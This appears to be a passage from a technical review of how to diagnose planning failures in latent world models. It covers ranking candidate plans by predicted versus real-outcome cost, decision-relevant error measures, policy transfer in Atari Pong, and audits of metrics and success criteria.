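On PushT and Reacher, the metric ranked candidates much better from real outcomes than from predicted ones, so prediction caused most of the ranking error. On TwoRoom, real outcomes also improved the ranking, but did not clearly improve the quality of the 30 lowest-cost candidates, the number that CEM keeps. The 30 candidates with the lowest predicted cost and the 30 with the lowest real-outcome cost shared only about 3 to 4 candidates, close to the 3 expected by chance.

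On Cube, however, the candidates are ranked in almost random order even when real outcomes are used. Four other model families gave the same result. The correlation stayed near zero even on starts where all 300 physical errors differed, so ties were not the cause. A more accurate predictor would not improve such a ranking, so the metric and the representation need testing first. On Metaworld, by contrast, Jia and colleagues found that the metric separated successes from failures well on real outcomes.

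For the four other families, using real outcomes improved both the ranking and the 30 best-scoring candidates in 9 of 16 combinations of model and task, including all four on PushT. The test also revealed a problem with the predictor's input. When Min and colleagues gave PLDM all the real past frames available on Reacher, its rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.72 without retraining. Before attributing errors to the predictor, a tester should therefore check that it receives the history it was designed to use.

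The same test can be repeated during training. On PushT, LeWorldModel's prediction error on these candidates fell by 82 percent between the first and tenth epochs, but the rank correlation of its predicted cost rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 68 percent, but the ranking did not clearly improve. Most of the reduction was in the shared error.

### Correcting one part of the error

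To find out which part of the error did more harm, Min and colleagues corrected each part separately, using the real outcomes. With $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ as the mean predicted and real latents, the corrected predictions are

$$C_j = p_j - \bar p + \bar z \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_j = z_j - \bar z + \bar p$$

$C_j$ has no shared error, and $S_j$ has no candidate-specific error. This is only a diagnostic, since a planner does not have the real outcomes in advance.

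They applied both corrections to PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA on four tasks, with 256 new starts each. PreJEPA, like DINO-WM, trains a predictor on frozen DINOv2 features. Shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting the smaller, candidate-specific part gave both a better ranking and a better set of 30 candidates. The six were DINO-WM on Reacher, DreamerV3 on PushT and TwoRoom, and PreJEPA on every task except Cube.

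In an earlier sample of 64 starts for DINO-WM on Reacher, shared error made up 92 percent of the squared error. Removing it left the rank correlation at about 0.63, while removing the other 8 percent raised it to 0.84.

In the 256-start test, no combination clearly favoured correcting the shared error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues selected the 30 best-scoring candidates after each correction, averaged their actions and executed the resulting plan. Correcting the shared error did give better outcomes there on PushT and Reacher, but the comparison was unresolved on TwoRoom and Cube.

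The cause of this reversal is unknown, and the two studies used different models and starts. Executing an average does not explain it, because on both tasks the 30 individual candidates were already better on average after the shared error was corrected. The inner product between the shared error and the candidates' differences also did not show which correction worked better in each of the 16 combinations. A tester should try both corrections on the model in question instead of assuming that shared error is harmless.

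The sizes of the shared and candidate-specific errors also depend on which candidates are compared. The 300 candidates come from the end of a search, when they have become similar, and similar plans tend to share their errors. When Min and colleagues compared four action sequences per start that varied more, candidate-specific error was the larger part in 15 of 16 combinations. Correcting the shared error takes one vector per start, while correcting the candidate-specific error takes one for every candidate, so a larger gain from the second correction does not mean that it would be easier to learn.

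### Training the predictor on differences between actions

If candidate-specific errors cause the harm, training the predictor to reduce them should help. Min and colleagues tested this in 72 runs, covering six training objectives, four tasks and three random seeds. They froze LeWorldModel's encoder and updated only the predictor. Every run trained on several actions from the same starting state, and some objectives added a loss on the differences between the actions' outcomes.

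They then tested three of the objectives in complete agents on 256 episodes per task. The table gives success rates (%) for the original model, ordinary squared-error training, and an objective that also trains the predicted change at each step.

| Task | Original | Squared error | With added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 89.1 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| TwoRoom | 85.9 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| Reacher | 59.0 | 58.5 | 56.1 |
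| Cube | 63.7 | 64.6 | 65.8 |

None of the added losses produced a confirmed gain over ordinary training with the same budget. On Reacher, the loss in the table reduced candidate-specific error by 8 percent, but the interval for its effect on success ran from -8.1 to +3.5 points. The intervals are wide enough to include modest gains or losses. The only clear change was the drop on PushT after ordinary squared-error training.

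Squared error can also fall for the wrong reason. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between candidates relative to the real ones, and $c$ the cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. The candidate-specific error, relative to the real differences, is

$$Q = 1 + g^2 - 2gc = (1 - c^2) + (g - c)^2$$

For a fixed positive $c$, the error $Q$ is lowest at $g = c$. If $c = 0.3$, predicted differences of the right size ($g = 1$) give $Q = 1.4$, and shrinking them to $g = 0.3$ lowers $Q$ to 0.91 without correcting their direction. On PushT, squared-error training reduced $g$ from 0.71 to 0.25 at 20 planning steps but did not clearly improve the directional part of the error.

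A predictor that gives every candidate the same outcome has a $Q$ of 1, so this value is also a useful baseline. DINO-WM scored 1.50 on TwoRoom. Its predicted differences from the mean were about the right size, but their cosine with the real differences was only 0.29.

Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, changed these differences in a LeWorldModel with frozen weights. They split the model's response to actions into a linear part and a remainder, then made the remainder larger or smaller for actions away from the centre of CEM's search. This changed which 30 candidates CEM kept and how often the agent succeeded, although the effects varied between tasks and checkpoints.

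They also trained models with an extra loss that makes latents move in straighter paths. The strongest setting raised success from 90 to 99 percent on TwoRoom and from 77 to 87 percent on Cube, but lowered it from 95 to 21 percent on PushT. This training also changes the encoder, so the results do not isolate the effect of the predictor.

### Regret and the decision-relevant residual

Lu and colleagues use their fixed pools of executed candidates to separate the predictor's mistakes from the metric's. Let $j$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, $k^*$ the one with the lowest real-outcome cost and $m$ the one with the lowest physical error $q$. The regret of choosing $j$ splits into a selection part and an objective part:

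$$q_j - q_m = \underbrace{(q_j - q_{k^*})}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(q_{k^*} - q_m)}_{\text{objective}}$$

Suppose the planner's choice leaves a cube 6 cm from the goal, applying the metric to the real outcomes would have led to a plan that ends at 3 cm, and the best candidate ends at 1 cm. The regret is 5 cm, of which 3 cm comes from the predictions and 2 cm from the metric. The predictions' part can be negative if a prediction error happens to lead to a better plan than the one selected using real outcomes.

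Across the released models, the agent made a wrong choice in 28 to 94 percent of states that it would have corrected if it had used real outcomes instead of predictions. In 0 to 20 percent, the choice was still wrong with real outcomes. Predictions caused more wrong choices than the metric did in every combination of model and task, including Cube.

This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' result for Cube, perhaps because the measures differ and the candidates came from different starts. Lu and colleagues check only whether the candidate the metric ranks first ends close to the best one, while Min and colleagues rank all 300. A metric might pick one good candidate and still order the rest badly, so a tester should report both measures.

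To isolate the errors that can change a choice, Lu and colleagues use the fact that adding a constant to all predicted costs, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the choice unchanged. The decision-relevant residual (DRR) is the error that remains after the best adjustment of this kind:

$$\mathrm{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\;b}\; \max_k \big|a\hat c_k + b - c_k\big|$$

where $\hat c_k$ is the predicted cost and $c_k$ the real-outcome cost. If $D$ is this largest remaining error, then

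$$c_j \le a\hat c_j + b + D \le a\hat c_{k^*} + b + D \le c_{k^*} + 2D$$

The middle step holds because $j$ has the lowest predicted cost. The chosen plan's real-outcome cost is therefore at most $2D$ above the lowest available.

In the line example, the predictions 5 and 6 give costs of 25 and 36, but the real costs are 1 and 4. Multiplying the predicted costs by 3/11 and subtracting 64/11 gives 1 and 4, so the DRR is zero despite the error of 16. For the predictions 1.6 and 1.4, no positive multiplier can restore the order. The best adjustment moves both costs towards 2.5, which leaves an error of 1.5. Twice this error is 3, the difference in real cost between the wrong choice and the right one.

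In practice, Lu and colleagues compute an average version, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real-outcome costs for candidates from one state. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.6, and they set the measure to 1 for any correlation of zero or below.

They tested the measure by training six released models further with three recipes each. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but action selection improved by very different amounts. DINO-WM on PushT and LeWorldModel on Cube each had one recipe that cut prediction error by 23 percent on the development pools, but the DRR fell by 19 percent on PushT and only 3 percent on Cube. On separate test pools, training closed 57 percent of the gap between predicted and real outcomes on PushT and 8 percent on Cube, where the change could be due to chance.

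Across the 18 cases, the reduction in DRR had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in selection, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in prediction error. Lu and colleagues' preregistered measure, the share of candidate pairs in the right order, reached 0.73. The cases come from only six starting models, so the size of DRR's advantage is uncertain. Computing DRR also requires executing the candidates, and the result gives little information about physical success if the metric itself is wrong.

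Better selection did not always raise the complete agent's success rate. With DINO-WM on PushT, the training that closed 57 percent of the gap left success at about 90 percent, although the agent ended closer to the goal. Lu and colleagues also combined three trained checkpoints by standardising their predicted costs, averaging them and penalising disagreement. This raised LeWorldModel's success on PushT from 89.6 percent with one checkpoint to 92.0 percent. One checkpoint with three times as many samples reached 89.3 percent, so the gain did not come from extra search.

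### Errors in the parts of the state that matter

Another approach is to ignore errors in anything that does not affect the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, propose decision-relevant prediction error for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb E\left[\frac1H \sum_{t=1}^H \sum_i w_i(\hat s_{t,i} - s_{t,i})^2\right]$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is one number in the state at step $t$, $\hat s_{t,i}$ is its prediction, and the weight $w_i$ is zero if that number is irrelevant. Unlike the DRR, this measure works on recorded rollouts and does not require a set of executed candidates.

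The test used a small grid where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Six of the 12 numbers in the state matter for this task, and the other six describe distractors. Adding noise to a perfect model produced two models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded in 97 percent of episodes when using the model with noise only in the distractors, and in 37 percent when using the model with most of its error in the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of -0.84 with DRPE and -0.25 with total error.

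The planner in this test uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the distractors cannot affect it. The strong correlation comes mainly from the 48 models with artificial noise. Among seven models trained on data, neither measure reliably ranked the models by success. The model with the lowest DRPE succeeded in only 4 percent of episodes. It had learned to predict only the relevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted away from the states it was trained on.

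Another failure came from a model trained on random movements, which rarely included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, the model predicted 0.19 for carrying the key, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Its average error was small, but every plan through the door failed in its predictions, so the agent never reached the goal. Testers should therefore measure error separately at decisive moments, such as first contact with an object.

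The weights are also a difficulty because they change with the task, and Wang and colleagues could not estimate them successfully from data. In the grid, labelling each number as relevant or irrelevant worked as well as using exact weights, but the numbers in a learned latent have no such labels.

### Running other policies through a frozen model

If an agent has a trained policy, the tester can freeze the world model and run a different policy through it. The agent's own policy is too easy a test because it developed together with the model and may rarely enter situations the model predicts badly.

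Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the world models of five agents that learn from images in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They first ran each frozen model with a policy trained separately in the real game. The simulated games had looked consistent under the agents' own policies, but under the outside policy, balls disappeared or reversed direction mid-flight, and paddles failed to respond.

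They then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's original training method, and tested each policy in the real game. Pong scores range from -21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | -5.5 | -20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | -9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | -13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | -11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | -21.0 |

All five new policies did much worse. The result extends beyond Pong, since new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games for each of the four agents tested. However, each original agent came from a single training run, so the table does not reliably rank the models.

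One possible explanation is that the model only has to be accurate near the current policy, because new real data keep correcting it during training. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER less so, and Simulus not at all, so continual correction is only part of the explanation.

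A low score in the real game can also mean that the new policy never learned to play inside the model. Comparing the policy's returns in the model and in the real game helps to identify the cause. A high return in the model but a low one in the real game suggests prediction errors, while low returns in both may mean that training failed.

Using an existing policy avoids this problem, but the policy must be competent, because a random policy earns the same return whatever it observes. *WorldModelGym*, Reka's benchmark for world models, therefore supplies a fixed, trained policy. Reka also has models choose from five action sequences with known outcomes, four of them similar, and scores the choice from 0 for the best to 1 for no better than random. This extends the comparison of candidates to agents that use rewards instead of a goal image.

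In Pong, the ball covers so few pixels that losing it barely affects the average image error. Lu, Xia and colleagues therefore added a loss on the pixels around the ball and retrained the models on a fixed set of recordings. The average score of policies trained inside the models rose from -9.6 to -1.0 for DIAMOND and from -16.8 to -5.1 for Simulus. DreamerV3 and TWISTER improved too, but STORM stayed at -21. Its main fault was that the paddle did not respond properly to actions, and the added loss does not correct that.

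### Finding the steps where an error matters

Once a tester knows that the predictor is at fault, the tester still has to find which predictions are responsible. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, compare rollouts that use real transitions at some steps and the model's predictions at others. They credit each step with its effect on the final return, starting with long stretches and dividing only those that affect the return. The procedure needs one real trajectory and a model that can start from any state on it.

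To test the result on learned models, they put real transitions into a rollout, starting with the steps that had received the most credit, until the model predicted the correct outcome. For DIAMOND on Pong, this took an average of 2.7 transitions across 14 games, compared with 6.0 when they chose steps by the size of the image error and 7.3 when they chose them by latent error.

On Cube, each rollout was divided into ten blocks of five steps. Repairing LeWorldModel's predictions required inserting real outcomes at 5.2 blocks on average, compared with 6.4 when the blocks were chosen by latent error. In one episode, the robot dropped the cube, but the model predicted that it picked the cube up again and so predicted a cost of 42. Inserting the real outcome at a single block raised the cost to 418, close to the real-outcome cost of 424. Other episodes had errors across most of the rollout, and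 only 18 of 45 episodes needed fewer than five blocks. A few extra recordings of the critical moment might repair the predictor in the dropped-cube case, but errors throughout the rollout call for broader retraining.

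## Testing the metric on real outcomes before optimising it

A better predictor or a larger search helps only if the metric gives good outcomes lower values than bad ones. The tester can check this without the predictor or planner by applying the metric to images of real outcomes. It makes sense to do this before improving the other parts, because an agent that minimises a faulty metric more thoroughly gets better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

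### Executing varied plans and comparing two orderings

In a simulator that can restore a starting state, the test runs as follows.

1. Choose starts and goals like those the agent will face, and collect varied action sequences for each. Random sequences, stretches of demonstrations, altered copies of a known solution and candidates from early and late in a search give a good spread.
2. Execute every sequence from the same start and save the final image and the simulator's state.
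3. Encode the final image and compute its distance to the goal latent with the planner's own code. This is the real-outcome cost.
4. Compute the physical error from the simulator's state.
5. For each start, compare the ordering by real-outcome cost with the ordering by physical error.

These steps use no predictions, and the planner at most supplies some of the sequences. If the two orderings disagree, the fault is in the metric or the representation.

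The choice of physical error determines which orderings count as good. For TwoRoom, *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the shortest route through the door. A dot against the wall can be a few pixels from its target in a straight line but still be far from it by that route.

### A high correlation with the wrong choice

Suppose five executed candidates have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the metric gives them the ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Let $d_k$ be the difference between the two ranks of candidate $k$, and $K$ the number of candidates. Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

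$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(1+1+0+1+1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The correlation is high, yet the metric ranks the second-best candidate first. How much this matters depends on the physical errors. With a tolerance of 20 units, the mistake hardly matters if the best two candidates end 2 and 3 units from the goal, because both succeed. If they end 18 and 23 units away, the agent fails although a successful plan was available.

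A metric can also pick the best candidate when its rank correlation is 0, as with the ranks 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. A planner that executes the candidate the metric ranks first would do well here. CEM would do badly if it kept the metric's top two, because it would centre its next samples between the best candidate and the worst. A tester should therefore report the physical error of the top choice and of the set that the planner keeps, along with the correlation.

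The rank that the metric gives to the truly best candidate is also useful. On long TwoRoom tasks, Li and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's cost had a correlation of 0.018 with route length and put the best candidate at the 32nd percentile on average. Among 300 candidates, about 95 would have ranked ahead of the best one. Li and colleagues scored predicted outcomes, so prediction errors may be partly responsible.

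### Distance, ties and nearly constant costs

A metric can have a good overall correlation even if it works only near the goal. To check for this, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, took pairs of recorded states and a goal, grouped the pairs by distance, and tested whether the state with the shorter route to the goal also had the closer latent. On TwoRoom, the fine-scale latents of their own model ordered 99.8 percent of the nearest pairs correctly but only 55.6 percent of the farthest. LeWorldModel ordered 52.4 percent of the farthest pairs correctly, and random guessing would average 50 percent.

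This test needs only recordings with known positions, so it can be run without executing any plans. If the positions are missing, the time between two frames can sometimes substitute for distance. In TwoRoom recordings, Li and colleagues found that this time had a rank correlation of 0.88 with route length, and 0.78 for pairs on opposite sides of the door. Time is a poor substitute when the recorded robot wandered.

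A property of high-dimensional spaces helps to explain why latent distances can stop growing. If every coordinate has mean zero and variance one, the average squared distance between latents recorded $h$ steps apart is

$$\mathbb E\lVert z_t - z_{t+h} \rVert^2 = 2d(1 - r_h)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $r_h$ is their average correlation over $h$ steps. Once $r_h$ has fallen to zero, moving farther away adds nothing. For two independent Gaussian latents with 192 coordinates, the distance averages 19.6 with a standard deviation of only 1.0. LeWorldModel's Gaussian training term pushes the latents as a group towards such a distribution. It does not force distant states to be uncorrelated, but nothing in the training requires their distances to reflect progress either.

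Ties in physical error can make the correlation meaningless. Most random movements of the Cube arm never touch the cube, so they leave it in the same place. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found sets of 64 plans in which 63 had exactly the same physical error. Such a set tests only whether the metric can separate one plan from the rest, and if all 64 tie, the correlation is undefined. Adding sequences that move the object, such as stretches of demonstrations, gives the metric more distinct outcomes to rank. Min and colleagues found almost no correlation on Cube even when all the errors differed, so ties are not the only problem there.

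Another warning sign is a cost that barely varies between plans. Wang and colleagues divided the largest cost among random plans by the smallest. The ratio was between 3 and 30 for LeWorldModel, but fell to about 1.005 when the model was trained without the Gaussian term.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so nearly constant costs could still be in the right order. But even small prediction errors would then scramble them. Zhao and colleagues give a simple condition for two plans whose real outcomes lie at latent distances $c_1 < c_2$ from the goal. If the predicted latents are off by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the predicted distances keep the right order whenever

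$$c_2 - c_1 > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

The tester should therefore compare the spread of the costs with the size of the prediction errors. A fixed threshold for the spread wouldn't make sense, because multiplying every latent by ten changes both the spread and the errors.

### Decision-metric alignment

Wang and colleagues give the property a formal definition. Let $c(a)$ be the predicted cost of plan $a$ and $q(a)$ its physical error. The latents are decision-metric aligned if, for every pair of candidates,

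$$c(a_i) < c(a_j) \iff q(a_i) < q(a_j)$$

Only the order matters, so the cost does not have to be proportional to the error. No trained model is likely to meet the definition for every pair, so Wang and colleagues use two rank tests to measure how close a model comes.

To compute Plan-Real Spearman, the tester draws 64 random action sequences from the planner's initial distribution for each of 30 start-goal pairs, scores them with the model, executes them, and computes the rank correlation between cost and physical error. The tester then averages the correlations over the 30 pairs. CEM-stage Spearman repeats this for 15 pairs, using candidates from the first iteration of a search, candidates from the middle, and the 30 lowest-cost candidates at the end.

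Both tests score predicted outcomes, so a low result may come from the metric, the representation or the predictor. Encoding and scoring the real final images from the same plans would show how much of it comes from the predictor, and the tester has already run those plans.

### How distortion and prediction error limit the ranking

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees the ranking is right. They assume that the predicted final latent is always within $\epsilon$ of the encoded real outcome, and that the encoder scales physical distances by a factor always between $\mu$ and $L$. For example, two states that are 10 units apart have latents between $10\mu$ and $10L$ apart.

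Let $D(a) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert$ be the predicted distance to the goal. Squaring it gives the planner's cost and leaves the order unchanged. By the triangle inequality, $D(a)$ differs from the distance for the real outcome by at most $\epsilon$, and the real outcome's distance lies between $\mu q(a)$ and $L q(a)$. Therefore

$$\mu\, q(a) - \epsilon \;\le\; D(a) \;\le\; L\, q(a) + \epsilon$$

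If plan $i$ is better than plan $j$, the order is safe when the highest possible value for $i$ lies below the lowest possible value for $j$:

$$\mu\, q(a_j) > L\, q(a_i) + 2\epsilon$$

Suppose $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 3$, and plan $i$ ends 4 units from the goal. The model will always rank it ahead of any plan that ends more than 14 units away. With a perfect predictor, $\epsilon = 0$ and the limit falls to 8 units. The remaining uncertainty comes from the encoder's distortion, which the real-outcome test examines.

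The condition becomes hard to meet late in a search, when all the candidates end at similar distances. It is also stricter than necessary, because errors often cancel. Wang and colleagues did not measure $\mu$, $L$ or $\epsilon$, but they checked a related condition on PushT, using 20 starts and five versions of the model. The share of candidate pairs that met the related condition had a correlation of 0.90 with the rank correlation, but the agreement it guaranteed was too low to be useful in practice.

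### From 49 to 93 percent with the same information

To improve the alignment, Wang and colleagues added two small networks to LeWorldModel's training and called the result DA-LeWM (Decision-Aligned LeWM). One network predicts the action from two consecutive latents. The other predicts the demonstrated action from the current latent and the goal latent. Both push the encoder to arrange latents according to what actions do. They discard both networks after training, and the planner uses the same squared distance as before.

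The table shows PushT results after one pass through the training data. The readout column gives the share of variation in the state ($R^2$) that a linear formula explains from the latent. A negative value means the formula does worse than always guessing the average.

| Training | Rank correlation, random plans | State readout ($R^2$) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 0.90 | 49.3% |
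| With the network for consecutive latents | 0.42 | 0.89 | 64.0% |
| With both networks (DA-LeWM) | 0.41 | 0.90 | 92.7% |
| Without the Gaussian term | 0.03 | -6.14 | 2.0% |

Success rose by 43 points while readouts of the action changed by at most 0.03. Anyone who judged these models by what their latents contain would have expected them to perform similarly.

The rank correlation accounts for only part of the gain. It rose when the first network was added but not when the second was, although success rose more with the second. The test is also insensitive to some faults. On PushT, the physical error was the distance between two lists of seven numbers, which included positions in simulator units and the block's angle. With the angle in radians, a 40-degree error changes the angle entry by 0.7, so it counts for less than a displacement of one unit, even though it is twice what the success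 criterion allows.

On TwoRoom, the version without the Gaussian term had a correlation of 0.01 but still reached 41 percent of its goals, while random actions reached none. A closed-loop agent can therefore reach some of its goals even when agreement on random plans is near zero.

Each version comes from a single training run, and the advantage shrank with more training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7 percent on PushT, compared with 96 percent in the published LeWorldModel results. On Reacher, where LeWorldModel's correlation was already 0.50, DA-LeWM gained only two points after one pass. The added networks also change the predictor's training, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from a better metric.

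The tests at different CEM stages show how agreement changes during a PushT search.

| Model | First iteration | Middle | Final 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.54 | 0.25 | -0.01 |

DA-LeWM ranks random plans better, but this advantage has almost disappeared by the middle of the search. At the end, neither model can rank the plans it has kept. These plans are hard to rank because they are very similar, and the figures still include prediction errors. In Min and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel's metric ranked last-round PushT candidates much better from real outcomes than from predicted ones. A score near zero at the end of a search is therefore weak evidence against the metric until the tester has repeated the test with real images.

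### How far ahead the ranking holds

A metric may work for nearby goals and fail for distant ones. Alrasheed and colleagues measured this for predictors trained on five frozen image and video encoders. They took points along expert demonstrations on Metaworld and had each model compare the expert's next few actions with 100 random sequences. The target was the demonstration image $L$ steps later. The model imagined $K$ steps and scored a sequence $a$ by how close it came to the target at any of them:

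$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \big[\, 1 - \cos(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\, z_{t+L}) \,\big]$$

The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences with a better score than the expert's. It is 0 if the expert's actions always rank first and 50 if the model ranks sequences at random. The plannable range is the largest tested $L$ at which the average percentile is 10 or lower.

The table gives expert percentiles for V-JEPA 2.1, one of the video encoders.

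| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps ahead | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With five imagined steps, the range was 10 steps for this encoder and 5 to 10 steps across all five encoders. The experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. Imagining more steps extended the range, but using a predictor 81 times larger did not.

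When the target is far beyond the last imagined step, all candidates end about equally far from it. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the gap between the average score and the best score, as a share of the average. On one task with a fixed set of starting points, the gap was 0.40 for targets 5 steps ahead and 0.03 for targets 20 steps ahead. On a drawer-closing task, the ranking reversed at 20 steps, and about 75 percent of random sequences scored better than the expert's.

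The choice of alternatives affects this test too. Once the model predicted as far ahead as the target, the expert's actions beat random ones almost every time with every encoder, so the test no longer distinguished the encoders. When the alternatives were slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, the percentiles ranged from 13 to 35. A test of a metric should likewise include both near misses and random outcomes.

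### The same test on real-robot recordings

The percentile test assumes that the recorded actions are good and does not execute the alternatives, so it also works on logs. Alrasheed and colleagues applied it to recordings of a real WidowX arm from the BridgeData V2 dataset. The ranking again weakened as the target moved away, and the plannable range was between 0 and 5 frames, at five frames a second. V-JEPA-2-AC, tested without retraining, favoured the recorded actions for a target one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten frames.

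These results are harder to interpret than those of a real-outcome test. The dataset has no success labels, so some recorded actions may have been poor choices. It also has no object positions, and nobody knows where the random actions would have led. A high percentile shows that the scoring process as a whole failed to favour the recorded actions, but not whether the encoder, the predictor or the metric caused the failure.

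A tester with only recordings might instead plot the distance to the goal along each demonstration and check that it falls. Alrasheed and colleagues found that it fell almost steadily, even for the distant targets where the ranking failed. The plot covers only successful behaviour, but a planner has to distinguish successful behaviour from everything else the robot could do.

### Perfect predictions and true distances can still fail

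To test whether better networks would solve the problem, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the encoder and predictor with the simulator. The planner ran each candidate plan in the simulator for five steps and measured the true distance of the hand, gripper opening and object from their target values. Across 16 tasks, the success rate was 92 percent when the target was 5 steps ahead and 41 percent when it was 20 steps ahead. Every episode that succeeded with the farther target also succeeded with the nearer one, and another 165 succeeded only with the nearer one.

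At 20 steps, the learned model reached 40 percent, about the same as the simulator. It was limited by the metric rather than by its predictions, because true distance was a poor way to choose the next five steps.

This is because reaching a target often requires a detour. Suppose a dot is 10 pixels to the left of a wall, its target is 10 pixels to the right of the wall, and the door is 30 pixels further up. One plan moves the dot right until it touches the wall, and another moves it to the door.

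| Dot's position | Straight-line distance to target | Distance along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 63.2 |
| Against the wall | 10.0 | 61.6 |
| At the door | 31.6 | 31.6 |

Measured by straight-line distance, the dot is better off at the wall, although moving there barely shortens its route to the goal. Moving to the door halves the remaining route but increases the straight-line distance. A robot arm faces the same problem when it has to move round an object before pushing it.

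An undistorted encoder would not help, because its latent distances would reproduce the straight-line distances. Wang and colleagues' condition has the same limit because it measures physical error as the distance between two states. A planner using a metric that satisfies the condition can still steer the dot into the wall. When obstacles matter, a real-outcome test should measure physical error along the route the agent has to take.

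Longer imagined plans help because they can include the detour and what follows. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, the simulator-based planner succeeded in 4 percent of episodes when it planned 5 steps ahead and 46 percent when it planned 20 steps ahead, with the same total computation. With four times as many candidates, it reached 55 percent. The remaining failures could come from the small search or from the distance measure, and the experiment does not separate them.

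Using nearer targets also works. With the learned model and five imagined steps, Alrasheed and colleagues raised success on the 16 tasks from 30 to 76 percent by replacing the final goal image with intermediate images five steps ahead. They took these images from an expert's run of the same episode, which an agent would not normally have. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance did not help, because both measure only closeness.

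### Reading the metric at the wrong step

An agent that replans will often execute only the beginning of each plan. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026), Vesessook and Yang examine what happens when the planner looks $H$ steps ahead, the agent executes the first $K$ of them, and the metric measures only the distance at step $H$. The agent discards the rest of the plan, including the step that the metric scored.

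For example, suppose one plan moves straight to the goal and waits there, and another waits first and moves at the end. Both are at the goal at step $H$, so the metric gives both its best score, zero. If the agent executes one step of the plan that waits first, then replans, it may pick such a plan again each time and never move, even though every plan it picks has a perfect score.

Vesessook and Yang found that measuring the distance at step $K$ fixed LeWorldModel-style agents on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing the distance over all steps substantially restored performance on a broader set of standard tasks. The networks were not at fault, though the low success rate had suggested they were.

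The repairs did not solve navigation tasks where the direct route fails. The best objective of this kind reached 26.5 percent, while agents that headed for intermediate waypoints reached between 79 and 93 percent on a TwoRoom task with a distant door. Measuring earlier may even make agents less likely to choose a detour, because the score is taken before the detour has brought them closer to the goal. Part of the waypoint agents' success may have come from the recorded data, since simply retrieving the nearest recording did well.

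The executed plans from a real-outcome test make it easy to check when the metric should be computed. The tester saves an image after every step and computes the metric at step $K$, at step $H$, at the closest point and as a sum over all steps. The best choice depends on how the agent acts. Alrasheed and colleagues' score uses the closest point, so a plan that reaches the target and then overshoots gets full credit. This does little harm if the agent replans after every step, but is misleading if it executes the whole plan.

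### Auditing the success criterion

The physical error and the success criterion are the standard for judging the metric, so they need checking too. If a goal is unreachable, missing it does not show a fault in the agent. Alrasheed and colleagues included a task only if a scripted expert solved at least 95 percent of its episodes within the time limit, and they dropped any episodes the expert failed.

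The goal image also has to agree with the criterion. When the image of the completed task came from a different episode, where the objects could be in other positions, success fell from 30 to 25 percent with five imagined steps and from 52 to 32 percent with thirty. The metric then measured how closely the agent matched an image of another scene, although success meant finishing the task in its own scene.

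A success criterion can also be too easy to meet. On Cube, an episode succeeds if the cube ends within 4 centimetres of its target, and Wang and colleagues list a 48 percent success rate for random actions. Many targets are probably close to where the cube starts. LeWorldModel's 63 percent after one pass is therefore only 15 points above chance, and the version with nearly constant costs reached 53 percent.

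Leaving out the episodes that need no action gives a clearer comparison. In Jia and colleagues' RoboCasa tests, executing the closest demonstration had a success rate 12 percentage points higher over all tasks than CEM started from demonstrations. On the 23 tasks that a plan of all zeros failed, executing the closest demonstration solved 21 and CEM solved 12, a gap of 39 percentage points.

What the criterion includes can matter as much as its tolerance. DINO-WM's planner put the object in the right place on 80 of Jia and colleagues' 112 Metaworld tasks, but the hand also ended where the goal image showed it on only 45. Someone who cares only about the object, such as whether a door is open, would accept all 80. Tolerances also vary between papers. On TwoRoom, the limit is about 2 percent of the image's width in the PLDM work and about 7 percent (16 of 224 pixels) in Wang and colleagues'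 work.

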